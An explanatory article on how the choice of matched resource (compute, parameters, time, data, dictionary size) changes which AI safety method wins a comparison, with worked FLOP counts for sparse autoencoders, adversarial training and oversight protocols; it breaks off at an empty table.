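# How the choice of matched resource decides winners in comparisons of AI safety methods

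## What it means to compare two safety methods fairly

AI safety methods are techniques for studying what happens inside an AI system, making it withstand attack, or supervising it when its work is hard to check. Researchers usually judge a new method by comparing its score with an older method's on the same task and metric. Most methods score higher with more resources, such as a bigger network, a longer training run or extra examples, so readers can learn little from a comparison unless the researchers hold some resource equal.

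When researchers compare two safety methods, the quantity they hold equal is the *matched resource*, and the amount of it that each method may use is the *budget*. If two groups each train a defence with 10¹⁸ floating-point operations (FLOPs, additions and multiplications), training compute is the matched resource and 10¹⁸ FLOPs is the budget.

### Why something usually stays unequal

Two methods can rarely match on every resource at once. Suppose two networks each have a million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The first uses every parameter once per input. The second passes each input through the same layers four times, so training it on the same data takes four times as much arithmetic, or compute. To equalize compute, a researcher must shrink the second network to a quarter of its size or train it on a quarter of the data, but then the networks differ in parameters or data.

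*Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) compares looping networks with networks that have extra layers. In its equal-compute runs, each method's number of training steps is the FLOP budget divided by the method's average FLOPs per step, so a method that uses more compute per step trains for fewer steps. In its equal-data results, the methods do not share a FLOP budget.

Models with similar parameter counts can need very different amounts of compute. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) measured an image classifier that cuts each picture into square patches. With patches 8 pixels wide, it had 86.5 million parameters and needed 78.5 billion FLOPs per image. With patches 64 pixels wide, it had 95.3 million parameters but needed only 0.93 billion FLOPs. Matching compute can distort a comparison just as badly. The same paper describes a case in which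 researchers cut a standard language model down to 20 million parameters and 6 layers to match the compute of a rival with 425 million parameters and 40 layers. The rival may have won in good part because the standard model had been made so small.

A comparison of two safety methods is fair only with respect to the resource it holds equal. Testing methods A and B with equal training compute can show that A is better at equal training compute, but showing that A is better in general usually takes more evidence than matching one resource can provide.

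### Three kinds of safety method

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites a language model's *activations* in more readable terms. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model computes from text and passes from layer to layer. A single number in such a list tends to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the common form of an SAE. An *encoder* maps the activation h to another list, z, which is usually much longer and has nearly all its entries equal to zero. Each entry belongs to one *feature*, a direction that the SAE has learned, and a feature is active when its entry is non-zero. A *decoder* multiplies each active feature by its entry, then adds the results to a constant b. This rebuilds the activation as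 ĥ = b + Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions. Training lowers the *reconstruction error*, the squared distance between h and ĥ, while penalising or capping the number of active features. Researchers hope that each feature will then match a concept a person can name.

The number of features an SAE can use is its *dictionary size*, or width, and the average number active on one input is its *L0*. Raising either one makes reconstruction easier. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) notes that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active feature per input could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly and explain nothing, since each activation could have its own feature. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of 256 SAEs for one language model, found that wider SAEs generally reconstructed better at the same L0. Dictionary size therefore counts as a resource,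 and researchers match L0 as well because it also makes reconstruction easier. *Aligned Training* (2026), for instance, trains SAEs at three dictionary sizes on the same 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) and makes its comparisons at equal L0.

Transcoders and crosscoders are closely related to SAEs. A *transcoder* predicts a component's output from its input instead of reconstructing one activation. A *crosscoder* learns features that span several layers, but requires much more compute. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that no SAE variant is best in every setting.

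**Adversarial training and attacks.** An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, such as a photograph with small changes to its pixels. An *attack* is the procedure that finds the alteration. *Adversarial training* makes attacks part of training. At each step the training program searches, within a permitted size of change, for the alteration that hurts the model most. It then updates the parameters so that the model does better on the altered input. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats attack and defence as two layers of one problem:

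min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here f is the model with parameters θ, x is an input with correct label y, δ is the alteration, S is the set of permitted alterations, L measures how wrong the model is, and E is the average over the data. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves et al., 2026) still calls adversarial training the most widely used way to make models robust.

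The inner search uses a lot of compute. It usually takes several small steps, which cannot run in parallel because each needs the alteration produced by the one before, as *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) points out. For classifiers of small images, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the compute for a training step with the customary ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step. Training the same classifier on the same number of images would therefore take about nine times as much compute with this attack as without it.

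To test a defence, researchers attack the finished model and report the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack causes the intended failure. A common test for image classifiers is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. For language models, the failure is often a harmful answer that the model should have refused to give, and a prompt that produces one is called a *jailbreak*. Researchers also compare attacks with one another, and in that literature "perturbation budget" means the largest change an attack may make to an input. This limit is part of the task, and an attack does not use it up as it uses up computation.

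**Oversight by a weaker judge.** Developers train models partly on judgements of their answers, and those judgements need to be right even when the model is more capable than its judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines *scalable oversight* as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. In experiments, a weaker language model often stands in for the human overseer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared several arrangements, or protocols, by the accuracy of the judge's final answers. Under *direct answering*, the judge works alone. Under *consultancy*, one stronger model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. In a *debate*, two stronger models argue for opposing answers over a few rounds before the judge decides.

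Debate has two speakers and consultancy has one, so for the same number of rounds, debate uses more computation and usually gives the judge more to read. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied a version of debate in which a critic may agree or disagree with a proposer's answer. They also ran preliminary tests with a second, independent consultant to see whether matching the computation used for answers would close the gap between consultancy and debate.

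### What a method can spend

Five resources recur across these fields. The last three rows of the table belong mainly to attacks or oversight.

| Resource | What it counts | What equal amounts can hide |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | Arithmetic operations, in training or in use | Memory delays; steps that must run in sequence |
| Parameters | Adjustable numbers in the network | How often the network uses each one |
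| Wall-clock time | Elapsed running time on stated hardware | Differences in how well programmers tuned the code |
| Data | Training examples or tokens | Computation per example |
| Dictionary size | Features an SAE or similar method can use | How many are active; the cost of finding them |
| Model queries | Forward and backward passes through the attacked model | Model size, input length, work by helper models |
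| Human labels | Judgements that people supply | The time and expertise behind each judgement |
| Length of argument | Rounds, or tokens the judge reads | Drafts and private reasoning the judge never sees |

A forward pass computes a model's output. A backward pass computes how the output, or its error, would change if the input or the parameters changed. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) counts both as queries, because some attacks make two per iteration and others make many more, so giving each attack the same number of iterations would favour those that make more queries per iteration.

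Reducing computation also does not always reduce running time by the same proportion. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026), a study of how language models can use extra compute while they answer, reports a method that needs 30% fewer serial passes than a close variant but finishes only 6% sooner. Programs may also enforce the same time limit differently. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), on software that selects and tunes models automatically, describes three systems that were given the same limit. Two treated it as a hard stop, while the paper's own system only checked it loosely inside a loop, so readers need to know how long each system actually ran.

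Any of these counts can refer to training or to later use, and a method may need little of a resource in one and a lot of it in the other. A network that shares parameters across its layers needs little memory in use, as Dehghani and colleagues note, but during training it must store about as many intermediate results as a network without sharing.

### Budget curves, Pareto fronts and ranking reversals

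A *budget curve* plots a method's score against the amount of a resource it has used, so it compares methods at many budgets instead of one. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) plots such curves for jailbreaks, showing attack success against cumulative FLOPs. Against an 8-billion-parameter model that had not yet had any safety training, all three attacks reached 100% success within ten queries, so they tie when matched at ten queries. But the average compute at which an attack first succeeded half the time ranged from 9.2 to 59.3 trillion FLOPs.

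Researchers can obtain the points on a curve by running the method afresh at each budget, with settings tuned for that budget, or by reading off intermediate scores from one long run. The second way takes less compute but can mislead. Dehghani and colleagues reproduce a case in which a training schedule designed for a short run led early but finished well below the long schedule. Intermediate scores from the long run would understate what the method can do on a small budget.

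A method is on the *Pareto front* if every method that beats it on one resource or score is worse on another. Suppose method A scores 80 using one unit of compute, B scores 85 using three, and C scores 79 using two. A and B are on the front, but C is not, because A scores higher with less compute. If C also has the fewest parameters, and the user cares about parameter count, C is on the front too.

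A *ranking reversal* occurs when A beats B under one matched resource or budget but B beats A under another, on the same metric. Rankings that change with the metric are often confused with reversals. For example, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, a variant with nested dictionaries, trailed slightly on the usual reconstruction measures but led clearly on tests of whether separate concepts get separate features. This is not a ranking reversal, because the two results use different metrics at the same budget.

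Changing the matched resource can reverse which method wins. A Switch SAE divides its dictionary among several small "expert" SAEs and sends each activation to only one of them, which saves computation. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide et al., 2024) compares it with the TopK SAE, a standard design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. The Switch SAE had lower reconstruction error when the two were matched on FLOPs per activation, but higher error when they were matched on dictionary size.

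Changing the amount of one resource can also reverse a ranking, if the two methods' budget curves cross. When Dehghani and colleagues enlarged a small image classifier, widening its layers gave better accuracy on small budgets and adding layers gave better accuracy on large ones, whether they measured the budget in FLOPs or parameters. They warn that a method that reaches a target score twice as fast as its rival may take longer than the rival to reach a slightly higher score, or never reach it.

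If the winner changes because the two methods' curves cross, a researcher can extend the curves and report where they cross. If it changes because the comparison matches a different resource, longer curves will not show which method is better, and someone has to decide which resource is scarce.

When the winner changes between two comparisons, the cause may be which resource was matched or how much of it was allowed, and two results aren't always enough to determine which. Suppose method A wins when both methods use 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and method B wins when both have 100 million parameters. If the 100-million-parameter runs each used 10²⁰ FLOPs, B might also have won a comparison matched at that larger compute budget, and the amount of compute would then explain the reversal. Plotting each method's performance across a range of budgets for both resources can separate the two explanations. Mudide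 and colleagues plotted both sets of curves for the Switch SAE. It led at fixed compute and trailed at fixed width across the sizes they tested, although the gap at fixed width narrowed as the dictionaries grew.

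## Counting what a method spends

To give two methods equal compute, a researcher needs a FLOP count for each. The count usually comes from a short formula, and it depends heavily on which parts of the computation the researcher includes.

### From parameters to FLOPs

Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. For each token in a forward pass, the network multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running total. These are two operations per parameter, so the number of operations in a forward pass is about 2 × parameters × tokens.

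The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, because the program makes two calculations at each layer: one for the layer's inputs, to continue back to the previous layer, and one for the parameters, to update them. Each calculation takes two operations per parameter. Adding the forward pass's two operations gives 6 × active parameters × examples for training. Active parameters are those the network uses on a given example. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this rule to study how language models improve with size, and researchers still start from it.

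Mudide and colleagues apply the rule to SAEs. An SAE with a 768-dimensional input and 24,576 features has one encoder weight and one decoder weight for every pairing of input dimension and feature. That is 2 × 768 × 24,576, or about 37.7 million parameters, ignoring the few constants. They trained for 100,000 steps on 8,192 activations each, about 820 million tokens in all:

6 × 37.7 million × 820 million ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs

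Running the finished SAE once over the same tokens would take a third of the training compute. For a Switch SAE, the formula includes only the expert that receives the activation and a tiny routing network. This is correct only for code that skips the other experts. A program that computes every expert and then discards all but one result does far more arithmetic than the formula gives.

The rule leaves out the arithmetic that a language model's *attention* layers do to compare each token with the others in the text. This arithmetic grows with the length of the text instead of with the number of parameters. Researchers who add a term for it don't always add the same one. For a model with L layers of width d reading S tokens, *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) adds 6dLS FLOPs per token. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) adds twice as much because it counts both of attention's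 large multiplications, while *From Bytes to Ideas* counts one.

Studies also differ on whether to count embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. Kaplan's group excluded them from both parameters and compute, while the later Chinchilla study included them, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) names this exclusion as a main reason the two studies disagreed about scaling, and warns that it biases estimates for small models. The survey *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) points out that FLOPs, a unit of compute, have no universal definition. Some researchers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total.

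### What the dictionary's own parameters leave out

An SAE trains on activations produced by running a language model, a step researchers call *harvesting*. The 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs above don't include this step. The language model in that experiment was GPT-2 small, whose 12 layers hold about 85 million parameters outside the embeddings. A full forward pass over 820 million tokens would take 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, three quarters as much as training the SAE. Stopping at the eighth layer, where the researchers took their activations, would reduce that to about 0.9 × 10¹⁷.

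With a larger language model, harvesting can take more compute than training on what was harvested. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) estimated the compute used by several methods on a model with 7.6 billion parameters and 28 layers, using 380 million tokens. Their own method, the *transcoder adapter*, is a sparse network that runs beside each layer of a base model and learns what later training changed. In the table, N is the number of parameters in the language model, P the number in the dictionaries at all layers, and D the number of tokens. The last column comes from dropping the N term from their formulas.

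| Method | Training FLOPs | 8k features per layer | 32k features per layer | Dictionary term alone, 8k / 32k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE or transcoder | 2ND + 6PD | 9.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ / 1.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Crosscoder | 4ND + 6PD | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ / 3.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transcoder adapter, full recipe | 14ND + 12PD | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7.0 × 10¹⁹ | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ / 3.0 × 10¹⁹ |

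For the SAE with 8k features per layer, harvesting takes 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, about three fifths of the total. Making the dictionary four times wider quadruples only the other two fifths, so the total grows to about 2.2 times its original size. If harvesting isn't counted, the total quadruples. Someone comparing narrow and wide SAEs at equal compute would give the narrow one 2.2 times as many training tokens if they count harvesting and 4 times as many if they don't.

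The adapter's 14ND comes from passes through language models whose parameters stay frozen. Frozen parameters need no updates, so the program skips one of the two backward calculations, and a forward and backward pass takes 4 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of 6. The recipe runs the fine-tuned model forward once (2ND) and the base model with its adapters forward and backward once (4ND). It then makes two more forward and backward passes in which one model's early layers feed the other's late layers (8ND).

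Counting these passes can change which method appears to use less compute. Hu's group gave its adapters 8k features per layer and notes that crosscoders for similar models have used 32k. At those widths, the adapter uses a quarter of the crosscoder's compute if only the dictionary terms are counted, but about 15% more than the crosscoder when the other terms are included. These totals omit attention. The training texts averaged about 7,500 tokens, so by the Kaplan formula attention would add roughly a tenth to the compute for each forward pass through the language model.

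Several SAEs can share one harvest of activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes saving a model's activations once and training on the saved set. If five SAEs of the 8k size shared a harvest, the harvest would take a little under a quarter of their combined compute. Adapters can't share passes through the model this way, because training an adapter changes the activations.

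Other methods do extra work in the training loop. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), which trains networks to solve puzzles, every step includes an extra forward pass that produces no update, so the paper counts the equivalent of four forward passes per example instead of the usual three. *AC/DC on a Budget* (2026) trains networks in which most weights are zero, and its totals include the gradient calculations used only to choose which weights to keep. According to the same paper, two networks with equal shares of zero weights can need different amounts of compute to run, because the zeros may be in different layers.

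### Dense and sparse arithmetic

The 6PD formula treats every feature as active on every token. In a TopK SAE with 32 active features, most of the arithmetic it counts is multiplication by zero, which a program can skip. Mudide and colleagues explain that existing *kernels*, the low-level programs that carry out operations on a GPU, already skip it everywhere except in the encoder's forward pass. The encoder has to score every feature to find the 32 largest.

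In the worked example, the encoder's forward pass takes about 37.7 million FLOPs per token. Each of the remaining operations involves only 32 features and takes about 49,000 FLOPs. The whole step takes roughly 38 million FLOPs per token, compared with 226 million by the formula, and the count for the full training run falls from 1.9 × 10¹⁷ to about 3.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. Either convention is defensible if the researcher applies it to both methods and the code matches it. Using the dense count for one method and the sparse count for its rival would give the rival about six times as much training.

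The gap matters most for dictionaries with large decoders. A *cross-layer transcoder* reads from one layer, and each of its features can contribute to the outputs of that layer and every later one. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such dictionaries on a 36-layer model. Each needs 36 encoder matrices and 666 decoder matrices, so it has almost ten times the parameters of 36 separate transcoders with the same dictionary size. Their method fixes the number of active features per token at 360, which makes sparse decoding simple. In the JumpReLU design, each feature has its own learned threshold, so the number of active features varies. Training code for that design can start with dense decoding and switch to sparse decoding once few enough features are active, so the FLOPs per step change during the run.

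Sparse coding has no encoder and finds the active features by solving a small optimisation problem for each input. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives separate formulas for the compute it uses in training and in inference. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) presents BeFOND, a method of this kind that refines its estimate of the features over 16 steps on average during training, with a cap of 100. The ordinary formula assumes one pass, so it would badly undercount BeFOND's compute.

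### Selection, judges and tuning

Researchers often use compute before the main run starts, such as when they select the most useful training examples. *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that comparing methods at equal training compute shows whether the selected data are better, but that the total compute, including selection, must be equal to show whether the procedure is worth running.

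Counting the compute used to select training examples can change which method wins. Luo's group cites work by Yin and Rush in which compute-heavy selection methods led when only training compute was matched, but methods that needed little compute won at small and medium budgets when selection and training shared one budget. Reuse across tasks can make a compute-heavy method competitive again. In the same work, one that scores examples by their gradients matched the best alternatives once 10 tasks shared the compute used for scoring, and beat them at 20.

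D4, which removes near-duplicate documents from training text, reduced the number of training steps needed to reach a given score by about 20%, saving about 4,300 GPU-hours. Preparing the documents for comparison took about 888 GPU-hours, so the net saving was about 3,412 GPU-hours.

Safety methods also rely on other models, as judges or as helpers to an attacker. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify every feature of an adapter that can hold about 229,000 features, using up to ten example texts per feature. Their cost table omits this work. OpenAI has not published the model's size, so outside researchers can't convert their calls into FLOPs, but they can report how many calls and tokens they used.

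Generating the training texts also took compute. A 32-billion-parameter model produced them, and at 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, generating 380 million tokens takes at least 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, half as much as training the 8k adapter. Hu's group used an existing public dataset, and anyone who does the same can reasonably leave this compute out, but a team that has to generate its own transcripts can't.

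Tuning compute is harder to count, because papers rarely report every run. Mudide's group tried 11 values of one setting on two Switch SAE designs, one with 16 experts and one with 32. If all 22 runs were full length, then by the group's formula they together used about as much compute as training one ordinary TopK SAE of the same width. A method without the Switch SAE's savings would need much more compute for the same number of runs.

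Some designs need repeated runs to reach the conditions of the comparison. Zhuo and colleagues aimed for 360 active features in a JumpReLU dictionary and got 452. Researchers can't tell in advance how many features will be active under a given sparsity penalty, so hitting a target means training again with a different penalty. TopK reaches the target exactly on the first run. A comparison that counts only each method's final run leaves out this advantage. Reporting the compute for the final run and for all runs separately would show it.

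### Distinct tokens and repeated tokens

In these formulas, D is the number of tokens passed through the language model for harvesting, and the number of activations the dictionary processes, counting repeats, for dictionary training. The 2023 SAE paper trained on 5 to 50 million activations for one to three passes. Three passes over 50 million activations give the dictionary 150 million training examples, but only 50 million are distinct, and harvesting them takes 50 million tokens.

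Two methods that each process 150 million examples may have seen very different amounts of text. Models usually learn less from repeated examples than from new ones, so Luo and colleagues ask researchers to say whether extra training uses new data or repeats the old.

The language model can also process more tokens than the dictionary is trained on. Zhuo's group ran the model over whole sequences but kept only up to 512 randomly chosen tokens from each. With a sequence of 2,048 tokens, the model would process four tokens for every one used to train the dictionary.

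Preparation can use more data than training. Vafaii's group trained its comparison SAEs on 50 million tokens of *whitened* activations, which are rescaled so that all directions vary equally, but estimated the rescaling from 500 million tokens. If the scarce resource is text from a rare source, that setup requires 500 million tokens.

### Memory

Memory often determines whether a run is possible. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a parameter takes 4 bytes, its gradient another 4, and the two running averages that the usual optimiser keeps for it take 8 more. The SAE in the worked example needs about 0.6 gigabytes for these. Scoring 24,576 features for a batch of 8,192 activations produces about 200 million numbers, which take another 0.8 gigabytes, so an estimate based only on the parameter count would leave out more than half of the total.

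Researchers can cut memory use by storing numbers less precisely. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, measured the training of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 262,144 features on one H100 GPU. At full precision, it took 49.6 gibibytes and 0.179 seconds per step. With 16-bit weights and 8-bit running averages, it took 22.5 gibibytes and 0.127 seconds per step. The FLOP formula gives the same number for both training runs.

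Saving resources by lowering precision made reconstruction of rare, unusually large activations about 23 times worse, which barely showed up in standard tests. A different rounding method reduced the error to about twice that at full precision. Comparisons should therefore hold precision equal or at least report it.

Recomputation saves memory by discarding large intermediate results and calculating them again when the program needs them. In the Goodfire tests, this halved peak memory, but each step took 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Many FLOP counts deliberately exclude the repeated arithmetic because it depends on the size of the GPU, not on the method.

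Measuring peak memory is safer than calculating it, because theoretical savings don't always appear in practice. Storing the running averages in 4 bits instead of 8 raised memory use at a million features from 45.5 to 77.3 gibibytes because of how the software library handled them.

### Wall-clock time

If a program kept every GPU at its maximum speed, running time would follow directly from the FLOP count. In practice:

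time ≈ FLOPs ÷ (number of GPUs × peak FLOPs per second × utilisation)

*Utilisation* is the fraction of the hardware's peak speed that a program achieves, and it is often low. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a large language model, gives 21% during steady running and 18% once slow restarts are included. Utilisation also works out at about 20% for Hu's adapters for the smaller model. Each adapter took 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and four and a half days on two A100 GPUs, each with a peak of 312 trillion FLOPs per second.

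Even a GPU's peak speed is uncertain. *LLMQ* (2025) reports that a large matrix multiplication reached only three quarters of the advertised speed on one type of GPU and slightly exceeded it on two others. NVIDIA also quotes a peak for sparse arithmetic that is twice the dense peak, and using it by mistake would halve the reported utilisation.

Running time tracks FLOPs fairly well when two methods do large dense multiplications in big batches on the same hardware. A GPU must fetch parameters from memory before using them, and with a big batch it uses each fetched parameter on many inputs. With small batches, it spends much of its time waiting for data. It also waits when one step needs the result of another, or when many GPUs exchange results.

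A method's training time also depends on how it is programmed. Zhuo and colleagues trained their cross-layer transcoder on 128 GPUs, starting with a program that took 1.025 seconds per step. Dividing the decoder differently among the GPUs cut this to 0.552 seconds, still with dense multiplication. Two sparse kernels that give numerically equivalent results took 0.436 and 0.355 seconds. Given the same training time, a method with a well-tuned kernel could easily beat a better method without one. The gains are smaller when the starting code is already good. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) reports a speedup of only about 5% over an existing TopK kernel.

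Picking the largest features requires few FLOPs but can take a long time. In *Spark Transformer* (2025), a standard routine for selecting the top values slowed training more than tenfold, while an approximate one slowed it very little. Whether selection saves time can depend on the machine. *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) timed layers that keep only the top values against ordinary dense layers, one input at a time. At widths of 512 and 1,024, the sparse layers were faster on a CPU and slower on a GPU. On the GPU they became consistently faster only at a width of 4,096.

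Methods trained for the same number of steps can still take different amounts of time. *Loop Dropout* (2026) compares five ways of fine-tuning a language model, using the same examples, number of steps and type of GPU for each. The average run took 94 minutes with the fastest method and 445 minutes with the slowest. Those times exclude the search for good settings.

Running times need as much scrutiny as FLOP counts, because they depend on which steps are timed. Vafaii and colleagues timed BeFOND against BatchTopK, a common SAE design, on about a million tokens using eight H200 GPUs. BeFOND took 33 seconds to BatchTopK's 2.7 at the smallest dictionary size and 989 seconds to its 70 at the largest, or 12 to 14 times as long. The timing began after the activations were loaded and whitened, and it excluded evaluation. Including the time to collect the activations would add the same number of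 seconds to both methods and shrink the ratio, most of all for small dictionaries.

A rival method's training time can be estimated from a short run. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* ran two rivals' published configurations for 12 minutes each on the same GPU as its own method, measured the time per step once it had settled, and multiplied that by the number of steps in each rival's original run. This takes little compute and compares all the methods on the same hardware, but it assumes that the speed stays constant. That assumption would fail for a JumpReLU dictionary that switches from dense to sparse decoding partway through training.

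## Choosing which resource to hold fixed

Once researchers can count what each method uses, they still have to decide which resource to hold equal, and that depends on what they want to learn. Testing an idea and deciding what to buy often require matching different resources, even when the two methods and the metric are the same.

### Whether an idea works and whether it is worth its cost

Medical researchers faced this problem in 1967, when the French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch imagined a trial of chemotherapy given for 30 days before radiotherapy to make a cancer more sensitive to it. *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* explains that the right control group depends on the question. To learn whether the drug improves the action of radiotherapy, doctors should make the control patients wait 30 days too, so that the groups differ only in the drug.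 To learn which treatment to give, they should start the control patients' radiotherapy immediately, as in ordinary practice. If the cancer grows during the delay, patients given the drug could do better than the control patients in the first trial but worse in the second.

A *mechanism comparison* between AI methods changes one idea and keeps everything else as equal as possible, like the trial in which both groups wait. A *practical-value comparison* gives each method the same total budget and lets its developers spend it as well as they can. Luo and colleagues give an invented example about data selection. Two plans each get 100 units of training compute, and the plan with selected data produces the better model, but selecting the data took another 20 units. If the total budget is 100 units, selection leaves only 80 for training. A plan that uses randomly chosen data can spend all 100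 on training, and could then produce the better model if the extra 20 units still improve it.

One matched comparison seldom answers both questions. Suppose a new SAE design halves the compute per training step. A mechanism comparison would train the old and new designs at the same width for the same number of steps, so the new design would use half as much compute. A practical-value comparison would let the developers use the saved compute for a wider dictionary or more data, but then a better score could come from the design or from the added width or data. The main exception is a method that scores better than its rival while using no more of any resource, though this result may hold only at the sizes tested.

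### Questions that narrow the choice

Which resource to hold fixed depends on how the result will be used. For research, *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) recommends controlling compute instead of money, because prices fall over time and large companies can run models more cheaply. For choosing a product, it recommends measuring the price itself. In June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for the language model Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B, although a chart of active parameters from Mixtral's developer implied that they cost about the same. A team choosing a method to deploy should therefore match running cost, while a team choosing a method to train should match the whole training budget, including selection and tuning. Neither team has to choose the method with the top score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) notes that a cheaper model with slightly lower accuracy may suit deployment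 better.

Often one group pays to build a method and another pays to run it. If building a method costs F and each use costs v, then n uses cost F + nv in total. A method B that costs more to build than A but less to run becomes cheaper overall after

(F_B − F_A) ÷ (v_A − v_B) uses.

*AI Agents That Matter* tested a search for prompts that were both accurate and short. The search added an upfront cost, but after 1,350 tasks the resulting systems were cheaper in total than the standard ones. An SAE that monitors every request to a popular model may soon recover its training cost in the same way, but one trained for a single investigation may not. People who download a finished SAE don't pay to train it, so they only need to compare quality and running cost. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) says researchers should also report the cost of comparing candidates separately from the cost of running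 the one they choose.

The next resource to consider is the one that users will run out of first. A team with one GPU and plenty of time will probably run out of memory, while a team with a deadline will run out of time. Matching a resource that everyone has plenty of penalises methods for using it. The test also has to use the resource as real users would. NovelQA, a test of questions about novels, asks all the questions about a book at once. *AI Agents That Matter* compared a model that reads the whole novel with a system that retrieves only the relevant passages. The two were about equally accurate. Retrieval cost half as much under NovelQA's procedure, but less than a twentieth as much when users asked their questions one at a time, because the model without retrieval then had to reread the novel for each question.

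Some resources are hard to measure. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* points out that efficiency measures either capture what people care about only indirectly or depend on factors such as hardware and location. Outsiders can usually look up a model's price even when its size is secret. *AI Agents That Matter* suggests publishing token counts beside prices so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change. If researchers can't measure the scarce resource, they should match the closest one they can measure and say what it omits.

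If the result will guide a much larger run, researchers also need evidence that the ranking holds at that size, which requires tests at several sizes.

### What each matched resource favours

**FLOPs.** A theoretical FLOP count does not depend on hardware or programming skill, so laboratories with different machines can compare results. Matching FLOPs favours methods that skip computation, such as the Switch Transformer, a language model that sends each token to one of many expert networks. Dehghani and colleagues found that it compared well with an ordinary transformer on FLOPs and speed but poorly on parameters.

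**Parameters.** The best reason to match parameters is that they largely determine whether a finished model fits in memory. Matching them favours methods that reuse parameters, such as the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer many times. In the same tests, it did well for its parameter count and poorly for its FLOPs. Equal parameter counts can also hide differences in compute. A language model with separate stacks of layers for reading and writing has about as many parameters as a single stack of the same total depth, but needs half the compute. Dehghani's group considers parameter count the most problematic measure to use alone.

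Matching **wall-clock time** makes sense when a deadline or a user's patience sets the limit. It favours methods that run many operations in parallel or have well-tuned code. Dehghani's group compared a 48-layer image classifier with a shallower, wider one of similar FLOPs and parameter count. The deeper network was clearly better for its FLOPs and parameter count, but not for its running time, because more of its operations had to run one after another.

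**Data.** Matching methods on data makes sense when examples are scarce, as with expert labels or records of rare failures. It favours methods that use a lot of compute per example, such as gradient-based data selection. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024), scoring the examples this way with a 7-billion-parameter model took 8.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, while a method that matched words took about 10⁸.

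Dictionary size is a good resource to match when people have to inspect or label every feature, because their work grows with the number of features, however little compute the dictionary needs. Matching it keeps the number of features to review roughly equal, but favours methods that use more compute per feature over those that use many features with little compute each. If a monitor is fully automatic and nobody reads its features, the compute needed to run it is usually a better resource to match.

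### When the choice changes the winner

Two numbers determine whether comparisons at equal width and at equal compute will have different winners. The first is the exchange rate between compute and width, c, where method B uses c times as much compute per unit of width as method A. The second is g, where B needs 1/g of A's width to reach the same score. If g is 2, B needs half as many features.

Method A scores a(w) at width w, and method B scores b(w). The definition of g implies that b(w) = a(gw). We assume that scores rise with width, compute is proportional to width, and both methods train on the same data.

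- At equal width w, B scores a(gw) and A scores a(w). B wins if g is above 1.
- At equal compute, A has width w but B can afford only w/c. B therefore scores b(w/c) = a(gw/c), and wins if g is above c.

B needs c/g times as much compute as A to reach the same score. The winner reverses exactly when g lies between 1 and c, and the methods tie in one of the comparisons if g equals 1 or c.

In the invented cases below, method A uses one unit of compute per 1,000 features. Both methods get 12,000 features in the equal-width comparison and 12 units of compute in the equal-compute comparison.

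| c | g | B with 12,000 features scores like A with | Winner at equal width | B's width on 12 units | B on 12 units scores like A with | Winner at equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
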